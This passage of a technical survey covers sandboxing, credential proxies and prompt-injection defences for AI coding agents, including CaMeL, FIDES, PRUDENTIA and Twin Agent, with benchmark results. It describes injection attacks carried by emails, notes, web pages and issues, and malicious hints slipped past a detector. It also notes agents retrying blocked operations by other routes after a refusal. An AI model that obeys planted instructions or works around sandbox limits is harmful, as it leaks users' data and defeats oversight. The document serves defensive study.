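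OpenAI's Codex starts with the sandbox on and the model reviewer off, while recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code start with the reviewer on and the sandbox off. A new Codex user therefore has firm limits but has to answer requests to exceed them. A new Claude Code user gets fewer interruptions but depends on a model's judgment for most shell commands. Users of either tool can turn on the missing control. Using both helps because the reviewer can stop a harmful push to a host the sandbox allows, and the sandbox can stop a harmful script that the reviewer approved.

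The GitHub Copilot app also leaves its sandbox off until users turn it on for each project (GitHub, 2026). If the operating system can't enforce the requested limits, the app's sandboxed shell fails with an error instead of running the command. This is annoying for the user but safer than a sandbox that silently does nothing. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows but still runs commands there.

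Aider relies on Git to undo mistakes. That works for edits to files under version control, but not for a command that deletes an untracked file or changes something outside the project.

### What stays outside the boundary

A tool with an active sandbox may still confine only part of what the agent does. Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the defaults for a sandboxed shell command:

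| | What the command can reach by default |
|---|---|
| Writes | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, apart from some protected paths |
| Reads | Most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials |
| Network | No direct connection; a proxy checks each host against a list that starts empty |
| Environment variables | Everything Claude Code itself has, including secrets |

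Codex allows similarly broad read access. Compilers, interpreters and package managers need files from all over the disk, so restricting reads breaks more work than restricting writes. But the agent may then be able to read secrets, which stay safe only if it can't send them out. Adding one host to the network allowlist can therefore expose more than the user intends.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude's file reader can still open it, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't limit its web fetcher. Hooks, local MCP servers and language servers (which supply an editor with information about code) run with the user's full access.

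Suppose the date-test project has an MCP server that queries a database using its own password and network connection. Even if the agent's shell has no network access, a request to that server could still delete a table if the password allows it, so the user has to limit the server separately. The `codex sandbox` command can do this, since it starts any program under Codex's limits. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) uses an MCP server as an example.

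Some shell commands also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Users can exclude commands by name, and Claude can ask to retry a command without the sandbox unless a strict setting prevents it. Such exceptions are hard to avoid because some programs don't work under the sandbox's limits, but each excepted command runs with the developer's full rights.

Gaps are likely when two mechanisms cover different operations. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, compared the permission rules and the sandbox in one research group's setup and found that each covered file reads the other missed, and that neither covered some reads. A user who wants to keep a file private therefore has to protect it in both the rules and the sandbox or, better, keep it off the machine where the agent works.

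### Containers and virtual machines

One way to close these gaps is to put the whole harness in a sandbox, along with its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. A container does this with the same Linux features that Bubblewrap uses, but it has its own files and programs, and the user chooses which folders to share from the host, the real computer. Private keys in the host's home directory are therefore absent from the container, rather than read-only, unless somebody adds them.

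A container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug can break out of it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, isolated from the host by the host's processor and a control program called a hypervisor. In a virtual machine, the same bug gives the attacker control only of the guest system. To reach the host, the attacker would need a second bug, in the hypervisor or in whatever connects the guest to the host. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly.

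Pillar Security divides the available products into four groups:

| Form | Whose kernel handles system calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an ordinary process | The host's | Bubblewrap, nono |
| Container | The host's | Daytona, which starts in about 90 ms |
| Container with a substitute kernel | gVisor, a program that intercepts the calls first | Modal |
| MicroVM | The guest's own | Docker Sandboxes; E2B, which starts in about 150 ms |

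A 60-millisecond difference in startup time is trivial when an agent works for minutes, so it is a poor reason to prefer a container over a microVM for coding. MicroVMs have other drawbacks, which Pillar Security describes as session limits and operational complexity.

People who run strangers' code have the best reason to want a virtual machine, with its separate kernel, because a malicious package could attempt a kernel exploit. An overeager agent that deletes the wrong folder won't attack the kernel, so any of these four would contain the mistake. Researchers have found ways out of several agent sandboxes and the makers have fixed those flaws, so installing updates is important. For most users, though, what they choose to share probably matters more than the type of boundary, because a microVM protects very little if it has access to the home directory and a cloud administrator's key.

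Agents often need to build and start containers themselves, for instance to test a web service with its database. OpenHands's usual Docker setup gives its main container control of the host's Docker service, which is convenient but close to giving it control of the host. Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* describes an alternative in which each microVM has its own Docker Engine, so the agent can start as many containers as it likes without touching the host's Docker Engine.

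### The agent inside the sandbox or outside it

Docker Sandboxes and Fly's Sprites run the agent itself inside the sandbox. On 16 November, Willison released prototypes that leave the agent running on the developer's Mac but send its commands to a Linux sandbox, which can be on the same computer (*External sandboxes for coding agents*, 2026).

For the date test, with Pi as the agent, it works like this:

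1. The developer starts the sandbox and shares the project folder with it, as writable or read-only.
2. The developer starts Pi with its built-in tools turned off and loads an extension that replaces them.
3. Pi's model proposes `npm run test -- dates`. The extension sends the command to a server on the same machine, which runs it in the Linux system.
4. The command can use the shared folder. It has no network unless the developer starts the sandbox with a proxy and allows particular hosts.
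5. The output goes back to Pi, which adds it to the conversation.

Willison prefers to run the agent outside the sandbox because an agent inside it can modify itself or its immediate surroundings. Keeping the agent outside also makes the boundary clearer and easier to audit. The article's diagram shows only two ways out of the sandbox, the shared folders and the proxy.

In Willison's design, anything the developer doesn't redirect into the sandbox runs on the Mac with full rights, so Pi's built-in tools have to be turned off. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar weakness, because it contains only shell commands and leaves the harness and its file tools outside. When the whole agent runs inside a microVM, a forgotten hook or MCP server runs there too, which seems safer for a developer who installs many plugins. Willison's design suits agents with few tools, such as Pi, and people who want to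 use one sandbox with several agents. The prototypes also support Claude Code and Codex, with more setup.

Willison built three sandboxes that accept the same commands. The first emulates a whole PC in Node.js and takes only two commands to try, with no other software. But the emulated PC is 32-bit, so it can't run programs that exist only in 64-bit versions. The second uses Apple's containers, and the third uses QEMU, a popular virtual machine program. All three provide Linux, so they don't help with building Mac apps. Wiesen objected to Windows Sandbox for a similar reason, because Codex needs the developer's actual tools and environment, which a separate system has to recreate.

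Willison wants these sandboxes partly for cheaper models and models that run locally, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. Willison adds that Auto mode and Auto-review are each tied to one product.

### Keys that the agent never holds

Containers and microVMs don't limit what an agent can do with credentials it already has. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) makes this point about agents with broad permissions, which keep every key they were given. An agent often needs some keys, for example to call a web service or the model itself. A proxy can supply them without showing them to the agent:

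1. The user gives the real key to a proxy outside the sandbox and specifies the host it is for.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a placeholder or no key at all.
3. The agent sends a request to the service through the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the host, adds the real key and forwards the request.
5. The agent receives the answer, which normally doesn't contain the key.

An agent that followed a planted instruction to print or upload every secret would reveal only the placeholder. The proxy has to read encrypted requests to change them, so programs in the sandbox must accept a certificate from the proxy. Software that accepts only the service's own certificate won't work.

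Willison's prototypes and Docker Sandboxes both offer this for hosts the user chooses. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) ran Command Code, a coding agent that Docker has no template for, in a microVM. Docker's proxy supplied the agent's API key from the host.

The agent can still use a key that it can't see. If the key allows deleting servers, the agent can delete them by sending a request through the proxy. Hiding the key prevents theft, which matters because a thief could use a stolen key for months, but it doesn't prevent misuse during the session. Preventing misuse requires either a key with narrow rights or a proxy that restricts which requests the agent can send, as well as which hosts it can reach.

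A coding agent rarely needs all of a developer's keys, and it needs none for the date test. Claude Code's settings can hide credential files from sandboxed commands and remove secrets from their environment. GitHub's app has separate settings for Git credentials and the credentials of GitHub's command-line tool, so a project can have access to just one of them.

### Sandboxes from other makers

People who use OpenCode, Pi or another tool without a sandbox can add a third-party one. Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, compares four of these: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. They differ in the type of boundary and in what the user can control.

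| Product | Boundary | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| nono | Landlock or Seatbelt limits on an ordinary process | Separate rights for each tool call |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Private Docker Engine; keys supplied by a proxy |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | Virtual hardware that hides the host's identity |
| OpenShell, from NVIDIA | Landlock and seccomp | Network rules for each program and host |

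nono is the easiest to fit around existing tools, because the agent stays on the developer's system and uses its compilers and libraries. Its newer feature, Agent Tool Sandboxing, gives each tool call its own limited rights and a "phantom key" in place of a real one. CapScope has a similar aim but checks rights in the harness, while nono relies on the kernel. On Windows, nono works only inside WSL2, which runs a real Linux kernel.

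NVIDIA offers a ready-made OpenShell sandbox for Claude Code, OpenCode, Codex and OpenClaw. OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections that its policy doesn't list. One example policy in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) lets `curl` read from GitHub's API but not write to it, and denies everything else. An administrator can change network rules while the agent works, but file rules are fixed once the sandbox starts, so a user who left out a folder has to start again.

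Published tests of such products are scarce. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported on four sandboxes: Claude Code's, nono and two of TNG's own. The testers built a fake app with a file full of API keys and tried six kinds of attack. No sandbox blocked all six, but TNG considered each better than no sandbox. Because TNG was testing its own products, its finding that they also missed some attacks is more convincing than a ranking would be.

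Companies can also build a sandbox from parts of another harness. OpenAI uses the Codex sandbox, Auto-review and separate agent identities to run persistent agents like OpenClaw.

### Putting the user's instructions into the kernel

A sandbox can prevent writes to a folder, but it can't enforce an instruction like "run the tests before committing". Permission rules in the harness could block `git commit`, but they would miss a commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing a project's instructions in the Linux kernel to address both limitations.

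They first studied what developers ask for. From 84 instruction files in 64 popular repositories, they extracted 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. Those 1,361 fell into four groups:

| What checking the instruction requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
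| Reading the contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| A sequence of events or a flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The last two groups of instructions, 45 percent of the total, are the ones ActPlane can enforce. An ordinary sandbox can't enforce the last group at all, because each event those instructions cover may be harmless by itself. The last group is the smallest, but 81 percent of the repositories had at least one instruction in it.

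Another difficulty is that most instructions leave out details that a rule needs. "The full test suite" means nothing to a kernel. Of the instructions that a program could check in principle, only about a quarter named the exact commands or files. ActPlane therefore lets the agent fill in the details, since it already reads the repository. For a project in the Go language, the agent might write this rule:

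```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

1. ActPlane translates the rule into settings for an eBPF program, a small program that the Linux kernel runs when chosen events occur.
2. The eBPF program records when `go test` finishes successfully anywhere among the agent's processes.
3. When one of those processes tries to run `git commit`, the eBPF program checks the record. It makes no difference whether the agent proposed the command or a script started it.
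4. If no test run has succeeded, ActPlane stops the commit and tells the agent why and what to do first.

The explanation matters because a normal sandbox returns only a short error code. An agent that receives "operation not permitted" may try several other ways to do the same thing, as CapScope's agents often did after a refusal.

For flows of data, ActPlane attaches labels to processes and files and passes them along, a technique known as information-flow control. Take the instruction that data from `.env` must not reach the network. Write L(x) for the labels on x. In simplified form:

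- when process p reads file f, L(p) becomes L(p) ∪ L(f);
- when p writes to f, L(f) becomes L(f) ∪ L(p);
- when p starts process q, q receives L(p);
- when p tries to connect, ActPlane refuses if L(p) contains the label for `.env`.

Copying the secret into another file doesn't get around the rule, because the label carries over to the copy. But the labels show only that a process had contact with the file, not what it then sent. A web server that reads a port number from `.env` would also get the label, and then it couldn't connect to anything.

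ActPlane lets an agent write rules for itself, but only to add restrictions. A privileged process loads the user's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't remove any restrictions. If a planted instruction makes the agent write weak rules, or none, the user's rules still apply. This resembles CapScope's frozen ceiling, except that the kernel enforces the limit.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark from the instructions they had collected. On it, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives, including text patterns on tool calls and a version of ActPlane that gave no explanations. ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9 percent, and compiling the Linux kernel, which creates many processes, by up to 8.4 percent. In a separate test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, safety rules that an agent wrote beforehand prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behaviour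 that occurred without them. That is a good result for rules no person wrote, but a user couldn't rely on such rules alone.

Matching programs by name is still a weakness. A rule about `git` would not apply to a different Git client, although other rules could still cover that client's file and network operations. ActPlane also needs Linux and administrator rights to load its kernel program. Developers can start nono or Bubblewrap without those rights, which may affect which tool they use on a company laptop.

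## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

A sandbox limits the damage a misled agent can do, but the model can still read and follow planted instructions within those limits. Privilege separation addresses this by splitting the agent in two. One part reads untrusted text but can't take sensitive actions, and the other takes those actions without reading the text.

### Two models and a controller

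Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the design that later work builds on. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker could have written, but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes things between the two models. A request to summarise the latest email would go like this:

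1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so without showing the email to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the user sees the summary.

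If an email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison lets the quarantined model send the privileged model only a category from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. Any other output might contain the planted instruction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't protect the user, since an attacker could use a manipulated summary to ask them to paste private data into a website.

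### CaMeL

Another flaw in the two-model design is that untrusted text can still change the data a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted their own address in the notes, the assistant follows its plan exactly and sends them the document.

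Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced a system called CaMeL. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request:

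```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = extract("document Bob asked for", notes)
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the label records the value's sources and who may read it. Each tool can have a policy, a Python function that examines a proposed call and its labels and then allows or denies it. With a planted address, the program would run as follows:

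1. `find_notes` returns the notes, and the interpreter labels them as coming from a file that other people can edit.
2. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and, because of the planted line, `bob@attacker.example`. That is a well-formed email address, so it passes a check on the type of answer.
3. Both values inherit the notes' label because they derive from the notes.
4. `fetch_document` returns the file, with a label listing the people who may read it.
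5. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls its policy. Suppose the policy requires that the address come from the user or belong to somebody who may already read the attachment. This address meets neither condition, so the policy denies the call and the document stays where it is.

The planted text changed a value, but it couldn't add a step to the program or change which tools the program calls. That holds however persuasive the text is, because the model that wrote the program never read the text. A model that reviews actions, by contrast, has to recognise each bad one and sometimes fails to.

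The guarantee doesn't cover every attack. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, planted text could still make it false. The policy in the example would block a message to the real Bob if his address appears only in the notes and nobody has shared the document with him. CaMeL can then ask the user, which brings back the approval prompt. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of answering questions.

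CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, perhaps after many minutes of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every step the program could take, and tests it against rules written in temporal logic. One rule for sending direct messages is

AG(call_send_direct_msg ⇒ recipient_trusted),

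where AG means "in every state on every possible path". Output from the quarantined model has the lowest level of trust, so a plan that sends a message to an extracted address fails at once. The model that wrote the plan then receives an example of how it breaks the rule and can try to repair it. CaMeLoT can also enforce an order, such as confirming an alert before cutting a computer off from the network. Its simplified treatment of loops means that it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

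### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put labels into an ordinary agent loop, where the model chooses its next action after each result. Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data a label (i, R). The integrity i is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read the data. If z derives from x and y, then:

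- i(z) is T if both i(x) and i(y) are T, and otherwise U;
- R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

A language model's output could depend on anything in its conversation, so by default the output gets the combined label of everything the model has read. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES has two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, requires that the decision to take it come from a trusted conversation. For data d sent to recipients Q, the confidentiality policy requires

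Q ⊆ R(d).

With these rules alone, an ordinary agent would lose most of its abilities after reading its first email, because everything it did afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as the two-model design does. Trusted fields, such as a payment amount, stay visible to the model.

The model can use a hidden value in three ways. It can pass the variable that holds the value to another tool without reading it. It can ask a quarantined model a question about the value, with the answer limited to yes or no, or to a short list of options. Or it can read the value in full, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. A yes-or-no answer also comes from untrusted text, but a policy may accept it because it carries only one bit. An attacker might turn a "no" into a "yes" but couldn't use the answer to dictate a new action.

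This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check the latest emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can find out whether there is a proposal, and only then decide to extract the details and create the entry.

### Patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six ways to do it, each meant to prevent untrusted input from triggering an action with harmful side effects. The group includes three people who also co-wrote the CaMeL paper.

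| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Misrepresent its own document |
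| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Change extracted values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change extracted values, unless a policy stops their use |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step but not the wording of the answer |

Context minimisation is mainly for public chatbots, where the user may be the attacker. A developer's request to a coding agent is normally trustworthy, unless it includes text pasted from a web page.

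### Tasks solved and attacks stopped on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack) and 36 attacker goals. It pairs each user task with the attacker goals for the same setting. Fixed checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

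*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reran CaMeL on the benchmark, and the table combines those results with the ones for FIDES. The FIDES task figures are averages of the four settings, and the FIDES attack figures are counts after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

| Model | Defence | Tasks solved | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 84% | 152 |
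| GPT-4o | Label checks on an ordinary agent | 42% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES without label checks | 61% | 21 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |

Both complete defences stopped every attack, but the agents solved far fewer tasks. Part of the loss came from models that were bad at using variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, FIDES solved 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. Hu and colleagues also limited CaMeL to three tries per plan instead of ten to save money. They note that CaMeL's original evaluation reported about 35 percent. All these models are old, so the loss may be smaller today.

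The zeros for FIDES also need careful reading, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That is a sensible way to test whether the checks work, but people deploying FIDES would have to label their data without knowing where attacks will come from, and any field they wrongly marked as trusted would have no protection.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences. In practice, an agent without label checks has to ask the user before each risky action, while one with them has to ask only when an action would break a policy. They therefore counted the approvals an agent needed for the tasks it completed, and built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES designed to need fewer.

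Unlike FIDES, PRUDENTIA tells the model about the policies and labels. The model can then plan around them, and it has to explain why it needs a hidden value before reading it. It can also ask the user to endorse the value as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

| Agent, using o3-mini | Approvals over the whole benchmark | Tasks solved with no approvals |
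|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Label checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, while completing about the same share of tasks. These reductions spare users many prompts. But the security claim depends on users rejecting any request that comes from an injection, and few of the testers in Anthropic's study did so. Endorsement also makes a careless answer more dangerous, because one "yes" lets the whole email direct the agent's later actions.

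PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, and needed no approvals. Between 14.6 and 61.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the site and model. But the user's tasks were only posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to choose its actions.

### When the next step depends on the code

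Coding is much harder to plan in advance. To fix the date test, CaMeL's privileged model would have to write a complete program before any model had read the parser, so it couldn't know which line to change. Costa and colleagues report that 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks and about 43 percent of its banking and Slack tasks require a sequence of actions that depends on what the agent reads. The same would be true of nearly all debugging tasks. Bouras and colleagues point out that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents but no coding work.

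Hu and colleagues measured the problem using 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues. They added an instruction to each issue telling the agent to write a secret code to a file or delete an existing file. In their strict version of the two-model design, the acting model could work on the repository but received nothing from the model that read the issue.

| Design, using GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
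|---|---|---|
| One agent that reads everything | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, their own design | 62.5% | 0% |

With strict separation, the agent fixed none of the bugs because the acting model had no description of them. CaMeL would let that model handle the issue as a variable but not read it, so the description still wouldn't help it find the bug. The undefended agent's attack success rate of 97 percent is probably so high because the issue is also the agent's assignment, so an extra request to create or delete a file looks like part of the job.

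One reply to the objection is to write a plan with branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model plans for several situations in advance, and the system chooses among the branches as it runs, without showing the planner the screen. An attacker can still use a fake button to make the agent choose a dangerous branch that the plan allows, which the paper calls branch steering. For coding, the more basic difficulty is that a plan can include "if a package is missing, install it", but not a correction to a function the planner hasn't seen.

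A more promising reply is to let a little information through. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow the quarantined model to send only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. For the date test, it could read the issue and return something like this:

```
file: "src/parse_date.js"     (chosen from the project's files)
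line: 42
kind: "off-by-one error"      (chosen from a list of bug types)
```

The three values give the acting model a starting point, and none of them can contain an instruction. The design also limits the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message. No attacks succeeded in three case studies on shopping, scheduling and bug fixing. Jacob and colleagues don't count false information as prompt injection, but a malicious issue could still send the agent to the wrong file, and the sandbox, tests and code review would have to limit the harm.

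Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for documentation and other people's code. A quarantined model would turn them into a formal list of functions, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent would lose all explanations and examples, which are often the reason a developer opens the documentation.

### Hints of a hundred characters

Twin Agent allows free text but keeps it very short. Its two models are almost identical and work through the task together:

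1. The Explore Agent reads the issue and everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It may send a hint of up to 100 characters about the next step, such as "parse_date counts months from zero, so January becomes month 0".
3. A detector, which is another model call, checks the hint for signs of an injection and can block it.
4. The Safe Agent, which never sees the issue, reads the hint and runs the next command. Both agents see the result.

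Short hints are enough because the Safe Agent already has most of the information the Explore Agent has and lacks only what the issue adds. Hu and colleagues base their security argument on the observation that current models are hard to mislead with so few characters. They don't claim a formal guarantee.

The researchers also attacked the design using knowledge of how it works. A program refined a malicious hint over 100 rounds, and the issue included an instruction for the Explore Agent to copy the hint word for word. In a separate test of that step, the Explore Agent copied it every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 tasks (4.7 percent of the total). When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, none of the attacks worked, so an attacker would need some luck, though one who can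 open many issues gets many tries.

Twin Agent solved 62.9 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with CaMeL's 30.9 percent, and let 0.1 percent of attacks succeed, but it doesn't offer CaMeL's guarantee. On the Slack tasks alone, the share solved dropped from 90.5 to 66.7 percent. Twin Agent also cost about twice as much per task as the ordinary agent.

The coding experiment treats only the issue as untrusted. The Safe Agent reads the repository and the output of its own commands directly, so an instruction planted in a source comment or printed by a newly installed package would reach it without going through the length limit or the detector. This may be acceptable when colleagues wrote the code and only the issues come from strangers, but it offers little protection to someone who has just cloned an unfamiliar project.

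The objection therefore rules out writing a complete plan in advance, but it is much weaker against keeping issues and web pages away from the model that edits the code. Source code is the difficult case, because that model has to read the code to change it. FIDES would let the model read it, but every consequential action afterwards would need the user's approval. The user could endorse the repository once, but that would amount to project trust and have the same weakness.

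### Sub-agents that report in free text

Several coding tools have features that resemble these designs. The closest is the sub-agent, which works on part of a task in its own conversation, sometimes with fewer tools than the main agent. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Claude Code has the most extensive support for sub-agents, which can be nested, while Aider deliberately has none.

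Suppose the main agent asks a sub-agent to find out which package the date test needs. The sub-agent can search the web and read pages but can't run commands. One page contains a planted notice that the usual package has moved and that everyone must install `dates-fixed` instead. The sub-agent can include the notice in its report, which goes into the conversation of the main agent, and the main agent can install packages.

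CaMeL's guarantee depends on the planner never reading what the quarantined model writes. A sub-agent's report to the planner breaks that condition, even if the sub-agent has no tools. Willison warned in 2023 that a planted instruction can survive in one model's output and mislead the next model that reads it. The Explore Agent copied every malicious hint, which shows how easily this happens when an attacker asks for it, and an ordinary report can be far longer than 100 characters.

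CapScope has the same weakness. A sub-agent that lacks permission to make an edit requested by planted text can still describe the edit to the main agent, which may then pass the job to a sub-agent that can write files.

Removing tools from a sub-agent still helps, because the sub-agent then can't act on a planted instruction immediately. A harness could get much closer to privilege separation by replacing the sub-agent's free-text report with a few fixed fields, as Jacob and colleagues do. Most model providers already support answers in a set format. Fixed fields would suit a sub-agent that looks up a version number or locates a bug, but not one that has to explain how a library works.

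### Read-only plans, markers and scanners

The read-only planning modes in Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe resemble the plan-then-execute pattern, except that the model can explore the project before it writes its plan. In the pattern, the model writes the plan before it reads any untrusted text. In a planning mode, planted text can therefore influence the plan that the user then reviews. The mode prevents changes while the model is reading, but after that, protection depends on the user noticing a bad step.

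A harness can also stay in read-only mode for the whole task, but then the agent can't write files, so it can explain a bug but not fix it. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, this mode reduced the attack success rate from 8.3 to 0.8 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by 34 percentage points.

Other tools try to make the model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text. They can put markers around the text, remove suspicious parts or scan it for instructions. gptme, an open-source harness outside the thirteen compared here, has a setting that blocks suspected injections in tool output. In Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues used a detector and reminded the Safe Agent that hints are untrusted. Each measure reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two worked best together.

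Unlike CaMeL's labels, a marker is just more text for the model to read, and the model can ignore it. CaMeL's interpreter keeps its labels outside the conversation and checks them before a tool runs, whatever the model has concluded. Scanners also depend on a judgment. Kolluri and colleagues cite research that got past a combination of two model-level defences in every case and found twelve others similarly easy to defeat. Markers and scanners can stop careless attacks with little effort, but they don't justify giving the agent rights that would be dangerous without them.

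Claude Code's model reviewer is closer to privilege separation because it doesn't receive tool results. But this protects only the reviewer, since the agent that proposes the actions still reads everything.

### Labels and the shell

Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial with working code, but adding labels to a coding harness would take more work than copying that code. Costa and colleagues wrapped AgentDojo's tools so that each part of a result, such as an email's sender, subject or body, got its own label. But a shell command usually returns a single block of text. The output of `git log` can mix messages from trusted colleagues with messages from strangers, so the harness would have to label all of it as untrusted to be safe.

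Labels can also be lost when an agent runs commands. If it saves a web page to a file and later prints the file with `cat`, the harness has to track where the contents came from, and a script may have copied them elsewhere in the meantime. ActPlane's tracking in the Linux kernel could supply that history. A harness that combined it with FIDES might detect when old untrusted text was about to enter the conversation. It would still need a rule for what the agent may do after reading that text, and a coding agent would need that rule within its first few steps.

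These tools wouldn't automatically gain labels from an orchestration framework that supports them either, because the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined don't use such a framework. Labels would be easier to add to agents that developers build with these frameworks for narrower jobs. A company's invoice assistant, for instance, may need only a few tools, and the developer who writes them can state where each result comes from and who may read it.

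## Orchestration frameworks and always-on agents

Developers who build an agent with an orchestration framework must choose its controls themselves, and the people who later use the agent often can't see or change them. If a developer gives a support assistant a shell tool and forgets to add an approval step, the assistant's commands run with the rights of the account running the program.

### What the frameworks provide

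The table shows how seven frameworks handled two of these decisions in late 2025, and some details will have changed since. Microsoft had by that time moved new development from AutoGen to its successor, Agent Framework.

| Framework | Where code written by the model runs | How a developer adds an approval |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Nowhere by default; an optional Python tool runs it in the developer's own process | A call to `interrupt()`, or a list of tools that must pause |
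| Microsoft Agent Framework | On the model provider's servers, if the developer adds a hosted interpreter | An approval setting on each tool |
| AutoGen | On the local machine or in Docker, depending on the executor the developer picks | A stand-in for the user as a member of the team |
| CrewAI | Nowhere by default; in Docker once the developer allows it | A setting that has a person review a task's result |
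| OpenAI's Agents SDK | On OpenAI's servers, if the developer adds the hosted interpreter | An approval setting on each tool |
| Google's ADK | On Google's servers, with the built-in executor | A confirmation setting on each tool |
| smolagents | In the developer's own process, under a restricted interpreter | A function the developer writes |

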